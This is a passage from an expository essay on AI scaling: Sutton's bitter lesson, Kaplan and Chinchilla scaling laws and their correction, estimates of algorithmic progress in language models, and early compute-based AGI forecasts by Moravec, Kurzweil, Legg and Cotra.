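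This useful limit on the lesson still matters in some sciences. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) treats the choice between built-in physics and more data as unsettled for models that predict how atoms interact. The symmetries and conservation laws that can be built into these models are truths about the world rather than a researcher's guesses.

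### Do language models obey the lesson?

Sutton is not sure that language models are the bitter lesson's greatest success, though they look like it. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people had used his essay to justify scaling them up. Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because their training text comes from people. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

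He also objected to how they learn. A reinforcement learner acts, sees what happens and gets a reward, so it has a standard for whether an action was right or wrong. A model that imitates text learns what a person would say, but gets no feedback on whether saying it was a good idea. It also doesn't change when something unexpected happens during use.

Patel replied that the two approaches combine. A model trained on text gets some answers right from the start, so rewards have something to reinforce. Models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. He accepted that people can always start with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly, perhaps because people get locked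 into their first approach.

His best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and beat AlphaGo, which had used them. But a computer can simulate Go easily and perfectly, which it can't do for most of the work people do. ICLR Blogposts argues from the same difference that models will always depend on people wherever human knowledge is part of what they have to capture, since somebody has to write the text. So far the combination Patel described has done far better at general tasks than anything trained on experience alone. Sutton's claim about language models is a forecast, and he told Patel that the bitter lesson itself was an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

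### Putting numbers on it

A company can't budget from the claim that more computation wins in the end, because the claim leaves out how much better a model gets for ten times the money and whether the gains are about to stop. With scaling laws, a company can estimate the first of these, at least for the loss.

A language model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens in a test text. A loss of L means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens.

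Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, provided that the other two were not holding the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the training compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents are small, so steady improvement takes large increases in scale. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, and halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

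The design of the network mattered surprisingly little. At a fixed number of parameters, the ratio of the network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. This supports Sutton's argument, but only within one architecture, because the constants in the scaling laws describe transformers and a different method would have its own.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion and trained on 570 gigabytes. The two worked in much the same way, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the power law continued over a further, roughly hundredfold increase in compute with only small deviations.

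GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its input, often performing it correctly with no further training, while its predecessor mostly could not. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-3 beat models trained specifically for some tasks, although not on SuperGLUE or SQuAD2, two standard tests of language understanding. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a participant in an expert discussion said the growth of ability with scale felt like "a law of physics or thermodynamics".

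Gwern Branwen's *The scaling hypothesis* (2020) drew the boldest conclusion, that intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. Small networks can handle small problems by memorising and using superficial patterns. When larger networks are given harder and richer problems, these methods stop working, and the easiest way left to reduce the loss is to learn something general. Branwen thought GPT-3 showed this happening at a cost that was trivial by global standards, and so expected much more from bigger models. If he was right, networks would learn most of the missing insights on Yudkowsky's list by themselves.

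### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and several other models on about 300 billion tokens each.

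Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that this advice was wrong in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. One cause of the error was that Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for shrinking the gradient descent step size in every run, and had measured losses partway through, before the steps had become small. Most of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

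Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test and needed about a quarter of the compute to run.

They summarised their results in a formula with three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. E depends only on the text, but the other four constants also depend on the method, so a new insight would appear as a smaller A or B, or as a larger exponent.

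The published constants were faulty. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a suspiciously narrow range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. That precision would have needed about 600,000 training runs, and they had probably done fewer than 500.

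| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The faulty constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the original paper's two other methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla, so the main finding held. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested it again in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* after noticing that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. The best ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. The constants that *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives for C4, a different collection of web text, also imply a ratio of 20.

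### A worked example

To find the best split, hold compute fixed at C = 6ND and choose the N and D that minimise the loss. At the minimum, a 1% larger model and 1% more data would reduce the loss equally, which means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With the corrected constants, G is 0.120 and the two exponents are 0.513 and 0.487. We can apply these values to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, and then to a budget a hundred times larger.

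| | 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.76 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of parameters | 72 billion | 766 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 1.33 trillion | 12.5 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.0806 | 0.0355 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.0766 | 0.0337 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9744 | 1.8864 |

The first column closely matches Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A hundredfold increase in compute reduces the total loss by only 4.5%, which is equivalent to choosing among 6.6 equally likely tokens instead of 7.2. But most of the loss is unavoidable, and the part a developer can reduce falls by 56%. That part shrinks as C^−0.178, so each halving takes about 49 times as much compute.

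The formula is a good guide to dividing a budget but a weaker one to what a much larger budget will achieve, so the second column is less certain. With the original constants, the predicted loss at the larger budget is 1.80. That is below the corrected value of E, so if the correction is right, no model could reach it. The original and corrected fits describe much the same experiments but give different estimates of how much room for improvement remains. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar weakness when it fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, with predictions getting worse as the gap in compute widened.

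Developers now often deliberately depart from 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users also cares about the cost of each answer. The European Commission's example model has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, a ratio of nearly 870. By the corrected formula, the best model for the same training compute would have about 25 billion parameters and a loss 0.05 lower, but it would cost almost seven times as much to run.

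### What a lower loss buys

The formula predicts a model's loss, but not what a model with that loss can do. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000 and Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, a difference of about 1%. But on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla appeared. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and no one could have identified those subjects from the losses.

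The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or don't matter much. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult piece of reasoning, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0. The average falls by 0.003, which is hardly visible on a chart, although the model has learned to reason. A model may also reduce its loss by getting better at names, formatting and turns of phrase, without becoming more capable in any way that people care about.

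*larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay from the GPT-3 period, made a similar argument. It accepted that bigger models would be useful but predicted they would not be smart in any way GPT-2 was not. They would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning but stay weak at actual abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. The Olympiad results refute that forecast but not quite the argument behind it, because the models that did so well at mathematics had been trained with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. A lower loss on text may have been necessary for their success but not sufficient.

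The gap between predicting loss and predicting capabilities matters for the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics. A developer can roughly predict the loss a larger training run will reach, which makes a huge investment much easier to justify than a search for an unknown insight, but may still not know what the finished model will be able to do.

### Running short of text

If compute grows fivefold each year and data grows with it, the corrected formula predicts that the avoidable part of the loss will fall by about a quarter annually. Gundlach and colleagues cite slightly slower compute growth for notable models in general, 4.1 times a year. At either rate, developers need roughly twice as much text each year, but the supply of human-written text grows more slowly than that.

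*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By the corrected formula, a training run that split its compute optimally between model size and data would use 300 trillion tokens at about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 80 times the estimate for Grok 4 (2025), and training compute growing fivefold a year would reach it in under three years. Many developers train smaller models on more data than the optimal split calls for, so they would reach the limit sooner. Repeating text can delay it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fades.

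Earlier warnings of a data shortage were somewhat exaggerated. Epoch AI points out that a popular essay on "running out of data" relied on the faulty Chinchilla constants. At the larger budget in the worked example, the estimated requirement is 29 trillion tokens with those constants, but 12.5 trillion with the corrected ones.

People learn language from far less data. *Headroom for AI development* puts the gap between a person and a small modern language model at four orders of magnitude, even though the model's developers chose its 10 trillion training tokens carefully. The comparison is not quite fair, because the person also has eyes, hands and an evolved brain, but the gap leaves a lot of room for a better learning method.

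Some developers have turned to training models on synthetic text, which other models generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake" in a 2026 podcast, according to the technology news site The Next Web. He wants systems to generate their data by acting. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, set out that programme in a paper. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes the paper as proposing a shift from human data to learning through a system's own interactions.

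### Scaling rewards and thinking time

Reinforcement learning on language models is a partial move in that direction. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The supply of attempts depends on computation rather than on how much people write. But the model learns little from each attempt, because a right-or-wrong score gives at most one bit for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, while ordinary text supplies a correct answer for every token. The method also works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. According to ICLR Blogposts, Sutskever has argued that the method takes more human knowledge engineering than text prediction did.

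The gains from reinforcement learning follow a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues measured them in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 chip-hours. The success rate rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off at a ceiling. Some training recipes raised the ceiling, but many changes had no effect on it. The team could predict the result after 100,000 chip-hours from the early part of a run. Reinforcement learning has therefore become predictable too, at least on tasks like those in its training. But more compute for a given recipe eventually stops helping, and further gains have to come from a better recipe, a better starting model or harder problems.

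The other new direction is to use more compute when the model answers a question. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it showed that accuracy on a mathematics contest rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used, both in reinforcement learning and in answering each question. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor. A developer pays for training once but for longer thinking on every question.

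The public evidence suggests that the returns to scale have held up for text prediction, in that each tenfold increase in compute still removes about a third of the avoidable loss. This pattern has always meant less improvement per FLOP as compute grows. There is less evidence for the largest models, because frontier developers no longer publish their losses. Abilities have kept rising quickly through 2026, but over the same years developers increased training compute, improved their data, added reinforcement learning and let models think for longer, so we can't tell from this rise how much further text prediction alone would improve abilities. In forecasting a new "age of research", Sutskever is betting that it would not improve them enough.

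## How much of the progress came from better algorithms?

Language models improved while their developers' computing budgets grew. On a strong reading of the bitter lesson, the larger budgets explain all of the improvement, and anyone with enough chips could have got the same results with the methods of 2012. One can test this claim with the compute-equivalent gain, which measures how much more computation the old methods would have needed to match the new ones.

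Gundlach and colleagues write that gain as a function of the budget, f(C), so that a new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches an old one with compute C. If f is the same at every budget, the innovation is scale-independent, and a test at a small budget is enough to measure the gain. If f changes with the budget, the innovation is scale-dependent, and a claim such as "a threefold gain" means little without a stated budget. Sometimes the old algorithm stops improving before it reaches the target, so no amount of compute would be enough and the gain is undefined.

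### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, which is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper uses 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each scored on how well it predicted the text of Wikipedia articles or another standard English collection. It fits the Chinchilla formula for the loss to these models, but multiplies the number of parameters and the amount of data by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a parameter in 2020 counts for more than one in 2015. The halving time is calculated from how fast those factors grow in the fitted formula.

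That rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so algorithms accounted for about 42% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. When Ho and colleagues instead estimated how much each factor had reduced the models' errors, compute's share was larger, at 60–95%.

They caution that no pair of models in their data shows the headline 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. Their method also can't separate better algorithms from better training text.

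A more serious problem is that the formula assumes all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. The method understates progress if a company with excellent algorithms is also good at collecting data, but such a company may instead see no need for more data because it is already ahead, and then the method overstates progress. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the method estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

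Some evidence suggests that the real error is large. In controlled experiments the exponent on data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit put it near 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so it could be nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, the study's first author, later wrote in an Epoch AI newsletter that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

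### Taking a transformer apart

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested components one at a time by putting older versions into a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The gain was a factor of 1.17 for a newer nonlinear function, 1.44 for a newer way of encoding each token's position, and 1.67 for a modern update rule compared with plain gradient descent. Moving the step that keeps numbers in range gave the largest gain, 1.87. Changing the step-size schedule made less than a 5% difference.

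Together, these changes gave a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would predict. Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer should have given a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. For four of the changes made to transformers since 2017, the predicted factor was 3.55 and the measured factor was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because nothing else in it suits the engine, so the test would make the modern engine look more important than it was. Multiplying the improvements reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate progress.

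Published estimates for changes they did not test suggest further gains of perhaps 2x from mixture of experts (where each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks), 3x from better data and 1.6x from better tokenizers. Multiplying these in brings the total to about 76x, still about 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

### A gain that grows with the budget

Most of the missing factor seems to come from how the gain changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and subtracted 1.9, the unavoidable part, from the loss. The rest fell as 86.2 × C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and 39.7 × C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in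 its compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. At 2017 compute budgets, the advantage was already about 77-fold. Undoing the later improvements to the transformer hardly changed its exponent, so those improvements help by about the same factor at any size.

The gain from the Chinchilla correction also depends on scale. Following Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data wasted little compute on small models but much more on large ones. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that rebalancing improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. They used the faulty original constants. The corrected ones give a factor of about 2.4, which changes the overall result little.

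| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The natural logarithm of 352 is 5.86, which is 72% of 8.12, the natural logarithm of 3,360. Together, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from data, many small improvements or errors in either number.

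The exact total is unreliable because it depends on the same long extrapolation as the 352-fold figure. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3. If the difference between the two exponents is off by up to 25%, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

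The growth appears within the measured range, and the gain from mixture of experts may also grow with the compute budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of it, one with a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other with a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain rises with the budget. If that is right, the scale-dependent share is higher than 88%.

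This would also explain why Ho and colleagues, who estimated the transformer's contribution separately, found only a 7.2-fold gain. Their formula uses the same exponents for every architecture, so the transformer's growing advantage looks like steady progress over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) imagines a world in which everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then only buys more chips. Algorithms there would appear to improve every year if they were measured against LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues quantify the effect. Transformers with mixture of experts seem to gain 63% a year as budgets grow when the baseline is an LSTM, but they don't improve at all when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, assuming a constant twofold gain over it.

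### Few insights, but large computers

The strong reading of the bitter lesson fails this test. A developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed about four more years of compute growth, at the then-current rate for notable models, to make up a factor of 352. One architecture accounts for nearly three quarters of the reconstructed gain, so the early writers on AI risk were right that a few ideas can matter far more than all the others.

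Early writers on AI risk expected a good idea to make up for a lack of hardware, but algorithmic progress mostly helped people who already had hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may amount to a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 from Moore's law over ten years. Developers at the frontier gained a factor of thousands, so a small team that used every published technique would still have fallen further behind them each year.

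Compute-equivalent gains compare one neural network with another, so they leave out the contribution of ideas that both networks share, such as gradient descent or learning by predicting the next token. They measure improvement only within deep learning and don't show how many insights a different kind of AI would need.

Test scores also suggest that frontier models improved mainly because of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Compute for the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The paper attributes 80–90% of frontier models' performance to compute.

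By contrast, the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a modest score needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period. Some companies were also up to 61 times as efficient as a typical small developer. These were mostly companies that concentrated on small models, though the evidence for that pattern is weak. Whitfill's objection applies here too, since these companies also chose their own budgets, but only a very large bias could overturn a comparison between 5,000 and 7.5.

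### How fast do algorithms improve each year?

Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things. The lowest comes from the small training runs in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which show a 1.57-fold gain per year when recipes and data improve together. That compounds to about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain calculated by multiplying the separate gains for data and recipes.

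Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies that better algorithms made training about 2.1 times more efficient each year, while Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of about 3. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 by relating training compute to the length of the tasks that models can complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running models triples each year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

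Studies of recent models produce much higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found a median efficiency gain of 10× a year, with individual cases ranging from 2× to 400×. It describes the method as "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied a similar method to models from 2023 to 2025 and found a gain of 16× or 60× a year, depending on how it combined the trends.

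As the title says, this is the speed of catching up. A developer that follows others can save a great deal of work by training on the output of a better model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model it learned from with 3% of the training compute. These savings depend on somebody having trained the bigger model first, and they do little to help the leader move ahead.

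In his Epoch AI newsletter piece, Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency across all of training improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two designs are not very different. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) offers one explanation, which is that most of the improvement came from better data. A small project called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a plausible guess at the sources of this 600-fold saving: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better data.

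Algorithmic progress for new frontier models seems more likely to be a few-fold a year than 20-fold or 60-fold. That is still fast, but it includes work on data that wouldn't count as an insight.

### Who found the insights, and with what?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the computation in the experiments that each original paper reported. The transformer's inventors did all their training on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 at half its peak speed could repeat that training in less than a day.

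| Innovation | Year | Authors | Published by | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (cutting text into tokens) | 2015 | 3 | University | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | Company | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| SwiGLU (a nonlinear function) | 2020 | 1 | Company | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention (faster use of the chip's memory) | 2022 | 5 | University | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 22 | Company | 1.1 × 10²³ |
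| DeepSeekMoE (a form of mixture of experts) | 2024 | Over 10 | Company | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 5 | Company | 3.9 × 10²³ |

The figure for Chinchilla must leave out the final model, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP by itself.

Small teams have kept making important discoveries, as Yudkowsky expected, but they now need much bigger computers. Five people worked on multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once, and they used nearly ten thousand times as much compute as the inventors of the transformer. Across the whole list, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If this trend continues, the typical discovery in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand H100s. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and universities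 produced seven.

About half the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, which a university department or a small company can afford. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic research dramatically. But his totals leave out failed experiments, follow-up work at larger scale, and anything closed companies kept to themselves, so the discoveries took more compute than he counts. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation in total but could still require an enormous machine. For example, nobody can properly test a method for spreading a training run over thousands of chips without having the chips.

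Ideas like mixture of experts can be very valuable to a company with a large but limited supply of chips. Josephson (2025) notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that DeepSeek-V3, which combines mixture of experts with other efficient methods, took 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million, on more powerful chips. Still, 2.8 million chip-hours is far more than a team in a basement could afford.

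Training models to reason may be the biggest advance since the transformer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* cites a 2025 analysis that found the improvement about as large as the transformer's on some tests, and Gundlach and colleagues cite the same analysis for an estimate that it was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. OpenAI, which released the first of these models, has not published how much compute it used to find the method. Reasoning training probably depends on scale, because a model must sometimes solve a problem before rewards can reinforce its correct solutions. Anson Ho suggests that someone could have had the idea in the days of GPT-2, but that it would have seemed a waste of time. Forethought also expects reasoning training to depend on scale, though it says no experiment has settled the matter.

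### Can a small experiment find a big idea?

The search for better algorithms is becoming partly automatic. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes to a model, tests them on small amounts of data and fully trains only the candidates that pass. A complete search took thousands of chip-hours for language-model pretraining and hundreds for reinforcement-learning algorithms. A machine with eight chips provides about 1,300 chip-hours a week, so a small, patient team could run such a search.

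Whether it would find the ideas that matter is less clear. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several known improvements on a scaled-down GPT-2. Three that work at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training. Josephson concluded from this and a survey of the literature that the largest advances, worth factors of 10 to 50 or more, needed a lot of computation to develop and confirm.

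The transformer doesn't fit that conclusion well. Its full value appeared only at scale, but it was already far better than an LSTM at 2017 budgets, and its inventors could see this on eight chips. AI progress researcher Tom Davidson also objects that a team can run experiments at several small sizes and extrapolate. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to spot a trend that an outsider would miss.

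Small-scale tests can overrate or underrate an algorithm. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small models and then fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but would overtake them with more compute. A team without that much compute would have good reason to discard such an algorithm.

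## Who saw deep learning coming?

In the early 1970s, Hans Moravec was trying to give a computer depth vision, and the mainframe he used was far too slow even for that. He concluded that a machine that could do the work of a whole brain would need enormously more speed and memory. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed. McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theory. He joked that it was short two Newtons and three Einsteins.

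Forecasters have disagreed in roughly the same way ever since. Some estimated when AGI would arrive by extrapolating the growth of computing power, while others thought that missing ideas mattered more and that nobody could predict when those would be found.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec needed a way to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions. He chose the retina, because biologists understood it fairly well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. The best-known version of his calculation is in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

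A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program of the time took about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 10⁹ × 100,000, or 10¹⁴, instructions per second.

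Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. Its special chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

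The step from retina to brain is shaky too. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate tenfold. His first estimate, in 1974, had been 10¹².

On an exponential trend, though, such errors change the predicted date only slightly. AI programs ran at about 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second in 1998, so they needed a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings, to match the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought computers were then doubling in performance every year, which would put the match in 2016. A doubling every 18 months would put it in 2024, and one every two years in 2033. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves these dates by three to seven years. Moravec expected $1,000 machines to match the brain in the 2020s.

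He also answered colleagues who took fifty years of slow progress as a sign that AGI was centuries away. Computers in general had become 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had spent those decades using machines that ran at about a million instructions per second. Their funding had shrunk, so they bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

### Kurzweil, Legg and Cotra

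The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method with a larger figure for the brain. In 2001 he put it at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 200 times Moravec's number, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. His books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave broadly similar dates for the hardware. In both, he expected the software to take several years longer and to come largely from studying the brain, and he predicted that the first machine able to pass for a person in conversation would arrive in 2029.

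Shane Legg published a probability curve for AGI in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. According to Aigazine, the curve peaked at about 2025 and had an expected value of about 2028. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg traced his view to Kurzweil's argument that computation and data would both keep growing exponentially, which he thought would make scalable algorithms more and more valuable. This reasoning is much closer to Sutton's bitter lesson than to a calculation about the retina.

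The most elaborate attempt came in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike Moravec, she estimated the computation needed to train such a system as well as to run it. Her report used six "biological anchors", guesses at how much training compute would be enough with the methods of 2020. The lowest, based on what a brain computes over a human lifetime, had a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was based on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. The anchors in between were for training a network roughly the size of a brain, and varied with the length of the tasks it had to learn from. Cotra weighted the anchors and estimated when some project could afford enough compute, given trends in chip prices, spending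 and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Assumed trend | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
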